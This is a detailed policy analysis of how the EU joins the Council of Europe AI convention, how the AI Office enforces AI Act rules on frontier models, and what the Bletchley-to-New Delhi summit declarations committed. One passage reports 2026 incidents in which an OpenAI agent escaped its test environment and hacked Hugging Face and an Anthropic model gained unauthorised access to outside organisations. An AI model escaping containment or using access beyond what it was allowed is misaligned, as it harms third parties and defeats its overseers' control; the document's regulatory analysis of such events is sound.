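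The member states keep some influence through the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body. The Committee can also have the Conference convened, and it must approve the text of any amendment before the parties can accept it. EU members hold 27 of the Committee's 46 seats, and each votes for itself. France therefore has a say over amendments to a convention it does not belong to. Canada, if it joined, could accept or refuse an amendment but would have no seat on the Committee.

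### One report or 27

Each party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, "and then periodically thereafter" (Article 24). The report must cover what the party has done about AI used by public authorities and about AI risks from private companies. If the convention took effect on the earliest possible date, the EU's first report would be due by February 2029.

One report for the whole EU would probably be enough for frontier models. The European Commission supervises the companies that make them, so it has the relevant facts (which developers it has questioned, what tests it has demanded and what fines it has imposed). Twenty-seven national reports would mostly refer readers to the Commission.

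National and local public authorities run the police, the courts, welfare offices and most border controls, and the AI Act leaves much of their supervision to national regulators. Separate reports from the 27 member states would show which governments had set up a regulator, how many staff it had, how many people had complained and what happened to their complaints. A single EU report could describe only the legislation or give averages, so the other parties might not learn where the law was working or which countries had done almost nothing.

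The Conference could fix this when it decides the report format, by asking an organisation to include a chapter on each of its members. Nothing in Article 24 prevents it. The EU could object that its members are not parties and have no obligations to the Conference, but the EU is itself responsible for their public authorities.

The drafters also "strongly encourage" parties to invite signatories that haven't yet ratified to share what they are doing about AI risks. That could bring the United States or Japan into the discussion before they join. It also leaves out the EU member states, because they are not signatories.

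### A clause written for parties that don't exist

The disconnection clause in Article 27(2) lets EU members that are parties apply EU rules among themselves, provided this does not affect the convention's "full application with other Parties". If France and the United Kingdom were both parties, France would have to apply the whole convention in its relations with the United Kingdom, while EU law would govern a dispute between France and Germany.

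Critics worry that a group of parties can use such clauses to opt out of a treaty. That condition guards against this, and for now the clause changes nothing, because France and Germany deal with each other under EU law alone. The clause was negotiated before the Commission proposed that the EU join without its members. The explanatory report refers to "the European Union or Parties that are members of the European Union", which left open whether the EU or its members would join.

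The clause could still come into use in three ways. If the EU fails to get its 27 votes and the member states join, the clause will apply to all of them from the first day. EU enlargement could also trigger it. Albania, Moldova, Montenegro and Ukraine are among the signatories that want to join the EU, and any that ratified the convention first would then be both an EU member and a party. Finally, the clause's second sentence extends the same treatment to other parties "to the extent that they are bound by" EU rules. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part in the EU's internal market, so as parties they could rely on EU rules in their relations with one another wherever those rules bind them.

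### How much of frontier AI the convention reaches

The convention covers activities in the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not regulate AI models as such and has no category for the most capable ones. Wider dangers, including those to health, appear only in the preamble, which encourages parties to consider them. A model that helped somebody make a biological weapon would plainly threaten the right to life, so the convention's general duties could apply, but it has no rules written specifically for such models.

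For a model already on the market, Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent, mitigate, monitor and document risks. Where appropriate, these must include testing before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties are binding but loose, because parties may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law can be enough, and under the explanatory report, administrative steps qualify as well as legislation.

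While a system is "not yet made available for use" (Article 3(3)), the convention covers research on it only if the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a developer tested an unreleased model on a live network and the model got into a hospital's patient records, the convention would cover the test, but it would not cover a test in a sealed laboratory where the model showed the same ability. According to the explanatory report, released systems should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development", so a party could then look back at how the developer built them. It is less clear whether the convention covers a powerful model that a company uses heavily inside its own business and never sells. The convention does not define "made available for use", so the company could argue that the research exclusion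 still applies.

One duty still covers research despite the research exclusion. Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange, "as appropriate", useful information about AI with significant effects on human rights, including risks that have come up in research. For frontier AI this may be the most useful sentence in the convention, since warning signs usually appear in testing. Having the EU as a single party helps because other governments would have one place to ask, but "as appropriate" gives the EU plenty of room to withhold a company's test results.

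The exemptions for defence and national security depend on how an AI system is used. If an intelligence agency and a bank both use the same general-purpose model, the convention still covers the bank's use.

The parties could differ most in how they treat private companies. By October 2026, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had filed declarations on this. The EU and Norway chose the stricter option, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States, home to several of the leading developers, has signed but filed no declaration. If it ratified, it could choose the same option as Ukraine.

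If the EU let a developer sell a dangerous model without proper testing, Japan, as a party, would have the same weak remedies as Britain in the Spanish police case. Under the explanatory report, those remedies would be slightly weaker, because the Conference can help settle a dispute only if both sides agree to involve it. The EU could also withdraw on little more than three months' notice. The only sanction in the text lets the Conference restrict a state's participation. It applies to a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law, or to a non-member state with which the Committee of Ministers has cut off relations on similar grounds. The clause was written for states and would be hard to apply to the EU.

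## Who enforces frontier AI rules inside the EU

If Japan complained that a dangerous model was on sale in Europe, the complaint would end up with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The EU is to carry out the AI convention only through its own laws, and this office does most of the enforcement for frontier models. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

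### Which models the strictest rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts.

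The threshold is fairly easy to check but only loosely related to what a model can do. A developer that finds a way to train with less compute could build a very capable model that falls below the threshold, and the extra duties would then apply only if the Commission noticed. The Commission must therefore adjust the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. It does this by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Raising the threshold could free some developers from their strictest duties without new legislation.

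Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside Europe must also appoint a representative there. For models with systemic risk, the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties:

- evaluating the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
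- assessing and mitigating systemic risks
- tracking, reporting and dealing with serious incidents
- keeping the model secure against theft and attack.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU rules require much more than the AI convention does. Other parties to the convention benefit from these stricter rules but have no treaty right to make the EU keep them.

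### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, and Meta did not sign.

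Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply to Meta as well. It has to show compliance in some other way, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in Meta's position should expect more requests for information.

The code has less legal force than its detail suggests. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code does not give a company a presumption that it complies with the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, cites this "limited legal effect" as a reason for removing the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act. Developers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. But the AI Office could not fine a signatory for breaking a promise in the code without proving a breach of the Act itself.

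### From a letter to a recall

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled. Article 101, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The same ceiling applies to refusing information or access. Christoph gives 1% for those refusals, but that tier belongs to the Act's separate rules on AI systems.

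The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the enforcement procedure. Evaluators may ask for the source code, the model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and as much access as the developer gives its own employees. They can also require the developer to turn off logging of their activity, so the company can't study their tests. A developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of roughly ten years.

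The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer broke the rules. The Commission put this power in a regulation about procedure, so a developer might argue that the AI Act never granted it. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it have a model withdrawn, and no court has had to decide the question.

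### Who supervises what

The Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models, and the omnibus extended its role to many of the products built on them. The work now divides as follows:

| Subject | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| AI systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model | The AI Office, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions |
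| AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines | The AI Office |
| Most other AI systems, and most organisations that use AI systems | National authorities |
| AI systems used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security | Nobody under the AI Act |

The AI Office therefore supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on them. If a Dutch bank used ChatGPT to assess loan applications, a Dutch authority would supervise the bank. If a Dutch intelligence service used the same model, the AI Office could still question OpenAI about the model's dangerous abilities, but no authority under the Act could question the intelligence service.

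The omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over the AI systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, so an inspection of a chatbot could help it build a case about the underlying model. But it can only enter premises inside the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their development in the United States.

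National authorities that suspect a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. When the request concerns an AI system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Governments outside the EU do not have this right.

### The first four months

The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it uses formal powers, such as fines and orders, when dialogue isn't enough, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page on its AI Act website.

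The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission didn't name the recipients and left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

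Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for answering falsely, and the omnibus uses the term in that sense for AI systems. The rules on models make no such distinction, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so a developer that ignored one of these letters would be taking a considerable risk.

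In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

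In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions to developers covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), external evaluation and how developers monitor people's use of models. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

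By early December the Commission appears not to have fined any developer, ordered changes to a model or opened formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. Four months is a short time for this kind of work. When the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms in 2023, it opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph notes that it had more staff to enforce that law.

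Staffing may be a bigger problem. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus gave the Office more work but addressed resources only in a recital calling for "adequate" staff and money.

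### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act may not cover the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which could matter more than the size of any fine. Constantin reports that lawyers consider the testing beyond the Act's reach because of its research exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates models on the EU market and excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach it. On this reading, a developer whose unreleased model hacked a company during a test would not have broken the Act, however careless the test was.

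The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not protect developers whose agent breaks into a real company. The developers could reply that the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials, and that they never meant to test the model outside the laboratory. The Commission could also argue that a company that later sells the model is required to have assessed its risks properly, including during development. If the model was already on the market when the test took place, the exemption would be much harder to invoke. The argument therefore depends on facts that are not public, such as which version of the model was involved and when the company released it.

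If the lawyers are right, the EU would also have a problem under the AI convention. The convention's research exclusion is narrower than the AI Act's because it does not extend to tests that could interfere with human rights, so the convention could then cover a break-in during a test that the AI Act exempts. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection and computer crime, would cover part of the gap, but they mostly apply after the damage and don't require anyone to assess a model's risks before testing it.

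### One regulator or 27

Supporters of the present arrangement argue that a single regulator controlling access to the whole EU market can bind foreign developers better than 27 national authorities could. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply regardless of where a developer is headquartered. One decision in Brussels can remove a model from all 27 countries, and developers can't seek out the most lenient national authority.

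Experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, supports this view. National authorities enforce it, and Christoph describes enforcement as slow and fragmented, with some authorities criticized for poor resources and inconsistent decisions. The AI Act's history also supports this view, since one of the omnibus's stated reasons for delaying some rules is that member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Expertise is scarce as well. If the AI Office's 40 safety staff were spread across the member states, each country would have one or two.

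The threat of losing market access works only on a company that wants to sell the model in Europe, and this summer's incidents happened during testing. A developer could also release its most capable models elsewhere and keep them out of the EU, and the AI Office would then have little hold over them. In September the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over their first documents voluntarily, so their cooperation doesn't show what the new powers can achieve. A developer's refusal to cooperate would be a better test, but no such case is public yet.

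There is a strong case for having a single regulator for models sold in Europe, because a small national authority would have trouble even evaluating a frontier model and companies would find it easier to ignore. Neither a single EU regulator nor 27 national ones can do much about models that never reach the European market.

### A single point of failure

Critics point out that a single regulator's failure can also affect every member state. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which negotiates the EU's trade agreements, promotes European AI companies, proposes changes to the AI Act, and will speak for the EU in the AI convention's Conference of the Parties. Data protection authorities, by contrast, must by law be independent of their governments.

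In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Most of the companies under the strictest AI rules are American, so a commissioner deciding whether to fine one of them would have to consider what US retaliation might cost European carmakers.

It is much harder to establish whether such pressure has changed any decision about AI models. The omnibus is weak evidence that it hasn't. If the United States had dictated its contents, the omnibus would probably have weakened the rules on general-purpose models, which weigh most heavily on American companies. Instead, it left those rules almost untouched and delayed others that affect many European companies. This evidence is weak because pressure is more likely to prevent an investigation from starting, which outsiders can't see.

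The Scientific Panel, companies that build products on a model, and employees of AI companies can bring problems to the Commission, but none of them can make it use its powers. A majority of the panel can send it a formal alert about a model, and a third of the members can authorise a request for information from a developer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and employees can report violations through a confidential channel. A member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would struggle to win because the Act mostly gives the Commission powers that it "may" use.

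With 27 national authorities, one could act even if the others would not. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Other European authorities then started paying closer attention. Under the AI Act, no national authority could take a similar step against a general-purpose model, although data protection authorities keep their own powers. The Commission can also use other laws. In January 2026, for example, it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But these laws don't provide a second regulator if the Commission is unwilling to act.

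So the structural criticism is sound, even though there is no public evidence that the AI Office has given in to anyone. A government outside the EU risks having no one else to turn to. If the Commission decides that a case against an American developer is not worth a trade dispute, that government can complain to the EU under the convention, but the Commission will answer the complaint.

### Changing the law that carries out the treaty

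The omnibus also shows how easily the EU can change the way it keeps its treaty promises. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, while the EU was preparing to ratify the AI convention. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than eight weeks after ratification. It postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, whose use could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as those for policing, border control and welfare. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

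Those are many of the uses for which the convention matters most. On the earliest possible timetable, the convention would have taken effect ten months before the high-risk rules applied to any police system. The Spanish police could wait even longer with a system they already had, because a high-risk system that a public authority was using before December 2027 needn't comply until August 2030 unless its design changes significantly. But some police uses, including most live facial recognition in public places, have been restricted since February 2025.

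The delay probably did not breach the convention, which is not yet in force. Even once it is, data protection law and the parts of the AI Act that already apply could satisfy its loose duties. In principle the convention will prevail over EU legislation, so someone could ask the Court of Justice to strike down a later amendment that conflicted with it. But the Court generally reviews EU laws against a treaty only where the treaty's provisions are precise and unconditional, and most of this convention's provisions are neither.

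The other signatories had no vote on the delay, and no rule required the EU to consult them. Parties to almost any treaty have the same freedom, and Japan and the United Kingdom can also amend their own laws. The EU differs because its 27 member states have no separate duties under the convention. If France were also a party, it would still have a duty to the other parties to adopt suitable measures for its own police while the EU postponed the common rules. Instead, a majority in the Council and the European Parliament can change the rules for all 27 countries at once.

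Changes can also make the rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, the same omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

For frontier models, the smaller change to watch for is a delegated act that moves the compute threshold. Raising it tenfold, to 10^26, could be a sensible response to cheaper computing or a way to spare particular developers. Other parties to the convention would have no vote on the change either, and might not learn the reasons for it until the EU's next report to the Conference.

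## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Once the AI convention is in force, the EU will at least have to report to the other parties. Governments have created no such duty at the AI summits. These meetings with AI companies began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit produced at least one non-binding declaration. The EU joined all the declarations below, and some or all of its member states also signed each one, although no member state has signed the convention.

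| Text | Countries | EU members among them | Countries outside the EU | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 6 | 22 | EU |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 | 3 | 7 | EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | 5 | 22 | EU |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | 27 | 31 | EU, African Union Commission |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 | at least 20 | at most 69 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |

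### Bletchley and the 21 absent members

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. Six of those countries are EU members: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. The list shows who attended, so the absence of Poland or Sweden doesn't mean that either refused to join.

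The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, to develop "respective risk-based policies across our countries" and to support a research network. They said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. The only date in the text is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again, and they did not agree to report on any of these plans.

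The EU's signature doesn't legally commit the 21 absent member states. Article 216(2) TFEU binds member states to agreements the EU concludes, but the declaration isn't legally binding even on the EU. Its closing note also defines "countries" to include international organisations "acting in accordance with their legislative or executive competences". On that wording, the EU signed for itself, within its own powers, and not on behalf of absent members such as Poland.

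Politically, however, absent members such as Poland would find it hard to disown the declaration, because the Council of the EU recorded on 30 October 2023 that "all delegations voted in favour" of endorsing the text for the EU. The duty of sincere cooperation might also constrain them, since a unanimous vote is better evidence of a common strategy than the Court of Justice had in the Swedish chemicals case. But the Bletchley promises are so loose that it is hard to think of anything a government could do to contradict them.

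The AI Act did far more than the EU's signature at Bletchley to commit the 21 member states that did not sign the declaration themselves. It applies in every member state, whether or not that state signed, and the EU had been negotiating it for two years before the summit.

### Who may commit the EU to a non-binding text

The Commission once argued that it could sign non-binding texts for the EU without asking the member states' governments each time. The dispute concerned Switzerland, which pays towards projects in newer EU members in return for access to the EU market. After Croatia joined the EU, the Commission negotiated a Swiss contribution of 45 million francs at the Council's request, set out in an addendum to a memorandum of understanding. The Commission signed the addendum in November 2013 without the Council's approval. The Council sued, and ten governments intervened on its side.

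Both institutions agreed that the addendum was non-binding, and the Council did not object to the money involved. The Commission argued that the EU's treaties entrust it with representing the EU abroad, and that it had only carried out a policy the Council had already set. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Council v Commission* (2016), Case C-660/13. It held that deciding to sign an agreement is a policy decision, "irrespective of whether or not that agreement is binding", because it requires weighing the EU's interests against the final text, which cannot be known when talks begin. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but maintained its effects to avoid harming relations with Switzerland.

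The judgment settled only that the Council must approve a text before signature. A note by the Council's lawyers, the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), concludes that the Council must also approve before negotiations open, and that both approvals are required for texts with many signatories and for texts that the Commission signs in its own name. This wider rule was the winning side's reading, but the institutions agreed on administrative arrangements in December 2017, and the Commission now treats two approvals as the normal procedure.

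The summits have often left little time for it:

- For Bletchley, the governments approved the negotiations and the endorsement in one written vote, which opened on a Friday and closed on the Monday, two days before the summit.
- For Seoul, the Commission also merged the two steps, because the organisers had told it late that there would be anything to sign. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) shows that the Commission was also to have room for later changes that did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions".
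- For Paris, the Council authorised negotiations in December 2024 and national officials discussed drafts three times in January, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). All governments then voted in favour on 6 February.
- For New Delhi, the Commission announced its intention to negotiate in January 2026 and sought endorsement of the text in February.

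The leeway for Seoul is hard to reconcile with a judgment that requires governments to check the final wording. Even the more careful Paris procedure did not fully meet that requirement. In the text that the Council of the European Union circulated the day after the vote, signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the published statement they "take notes" of discussions elsewhere. The change is trivial, but a host could alter a more important sentence just as late.

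The 2016 judgment did not decide whether member states may sign beside the EU. They probably may sign a non-binding text, because the lorry drivers' case restricts only obligations, and such a text contains none. That would explain why governments that could not join the AI convention were free to sign declarations on much the same subject.

### The risk thresholds promised at Seoul

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces three texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration, with an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the most specific text on frontier risk from any of the four summits. Ireland had been at Bletchley but was not among the 27. China attended the ministers' meeting but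 did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks by meaningfully helping non-state groups to develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying itself without permission. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, meaning the levels at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

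Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the countries had committed to "shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' text is much weaker. The ministers planned to work on thresholds and hoped to have proposals by a certain date, but the text did not require everyone to use the same ones.

Even so, the plan had a subject and a deadline, so its outcome can be checked. The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds or proposals. Its signatories commended the earlier summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there" and promised to keep addressing risks "to information integrity". The draft New Delhi declaration in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) retreats further. It does not contain the words "frontier" or "risk", and it recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led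 voluntary measures".

The ministers had not said who would report on the plan or to whom, so no government had to explain why it lapsed. The EU and five of its members had endorsed it, including France, which hosted the Paris summit where the proposals were due. The closest thing to a report within the EU was a note on the follow-up to Paris, which France sent to fellow governments in May 2025. France described its summit as "a diplomatic success", according to the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025).

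The EU made progress on its own through its Code of Practice, which has developers define tiers of systemic risk and decide which they will accept. But each company sets its own tiers, and the Seoul plan had little influence on them, since the AI Act already required the EU to have a code.

### What became of the company pledges

Sixteen AI companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. According to the UK government, the companies came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and to take advice from governments and AI safety institutes when setting the thresholds at which they would consider a risk unmanageable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

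Four more companies joined later. In March 2025 METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, all of them among the 20 that had made the pledge. Mistral AI, the only EU company to have made the pledge, was not one of the 12. Several companies, including Meta and Amazon, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably had some effect. But the eight that missed it faced no penalty, and each of the others decided for itself what counted as an adequate framework.

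Governments added very little to the pledge companies made in Seoul. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of the ten countries and the EU only "note" it, and the Paris signatories noted it again. Neither France nor the Commission gained a right to see a company's test results or to object to its thresholds. Meta, which joined the Seoul pledge but not the Code of Practice, has to answer the AI Office's questions only because of the AI Act.

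A summit can still prompt companies to act, as the many frameworks published shortly before the Paris summit suggest. Publicity and a fixed date prompted them, and both would have worked just as well if only the EU or only its member states had signed.

### How hosts and newspapers counted

The Bletchley and Seoul totals are simple, because the hosts and most newspapers counted the countries and added the EU. The Paris total is harder to interpret. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued by the French president's press service, numbers 73 signatories, including Hugging Face, a Paris university and a consumer group. It lists all 27 EU members under their own names and again in the entry "European Commission (and the 27 member states)". Estonia appears three times, because it is also listed twice under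 its own name.

The bracket in that entry is also wrong about who authorised what. The governments had voted for the Commission to endorse the statement on behalf of the Union, and each signed separately for its own country.

A cleaner list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gave 58, and reported that the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed. The French list also numbers 58 countries, but it counts Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries, perhaps because others had joined by then.

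After New Delhi, the press gave at least five totals within a few days:

- 86 countries and two international organisations, in Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026)
- 88 countries and organisations, in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026)
- 89 countries and the EU, in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026)
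- 91 countries and organisations, in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026)
- "91 Nations", in the headline of The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The New Delhi Declaration was first endorsed by 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined a few days later, bringing the total to 89 countries and two organisations. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs together name at least 20 EU members, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The United States and China also endorsed the text.

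### The African Union's signature

The African Union Commission, the secretariat of an organisation of 55 states, signed in Paris, as did seven of those states: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The pattern of signatures resembles that at Bletchley, where the EU signed and most of its members did not.

The resemblance is superficial, because the 21 EU governments missing from Bletchley had all voted for the text and were about to share one law on frontier models and one regulator. The African Union has no such law or regulator. According to the African Union, its Continental AI Strategy, adopted in 2024, sets out principles. The African Union Commission's signature therefore gave other governments no leverage over a developer in Egypt, which had not itself signed in Paris.

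The African Union Commission did not endorse the New Delhi declaration, but Ethiopia, Tanzania, Botswana and other African states did so individually. The New Delhi list of endorsers is therefore a better guide to Ethiopia's position than the Paris list, even though the African Union has its headquarters in Ethiopia.

### Inflated numbers or two levels of government

The figures support the complaint that double signing inflates the numbers. The total rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 58 in Paris, but 21 of the 30 extra countries were EU members that had already voted for the EU to endorse Bletchley. Outside the EU, the number rose only from 22 to 31. The higher total also obscures the fact that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and the United Kingdom, which had started the series, did not sign in Paris.

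The argument for double signing is that it commits two levels of government with different powers, and this is largely true of the Paris statement. Much of the text concerns jobs, skills, energy and publicly funded AI, where national governments hold most of the money and often the authority. Germany, Finland, France and Slovenia were founding members of the statement's platform for public-interest AI, but the EU was not. Italy treated endorsing the statement and joining the platform as separate decisions. It voted for the EU's endorsement but told the Council of the EU that it would decide later whether to join the platform.

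The defence is much weaker for frontier AI. The AI Office supervises the models, so a national signature mainly adds what a government can do alongside the Office, such as paying for safety research or lending experts. These texts mostly leave out national security, the one field where EU members alone could answer for the use of frontier models. A footnote to the Paris statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI", in line with earlier summits. That excludes military use and probably much intelligence work, so the members' signatures do little to fill the gap left by their absence from the AI convention.

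None of the declarations specifies which promises are the EU's responsibility and which are its members'. The Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals at least required a declaration of competence, however vague. If Japan had asked in 2025 what had happened to the Seoul thresholds, France and the EU could each have referred it to the other without breaking a promise.

Double signing is therefore reasonable for broad texts like those from Paris and New Delhi, as long as hosts list the EU, its members and other signatories separately. On frontier risk, a second signature matters much less than giving a named person a task. If the Seoul ministers had asked the Commission to bring the EU's proposed thresholds to Paris, everyone there would have noticed that it had not done so.

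## EU and national seats in the network of AI safety institutes

One of the Seoul texts, an annex to the leaders' declaration, had a lasting result. The UK government published it as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to build a network around AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The ten countries included three EU members, France, Germany and Italy.

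The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. According to the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul text, while Germany and Italy had signed it but took no seats.

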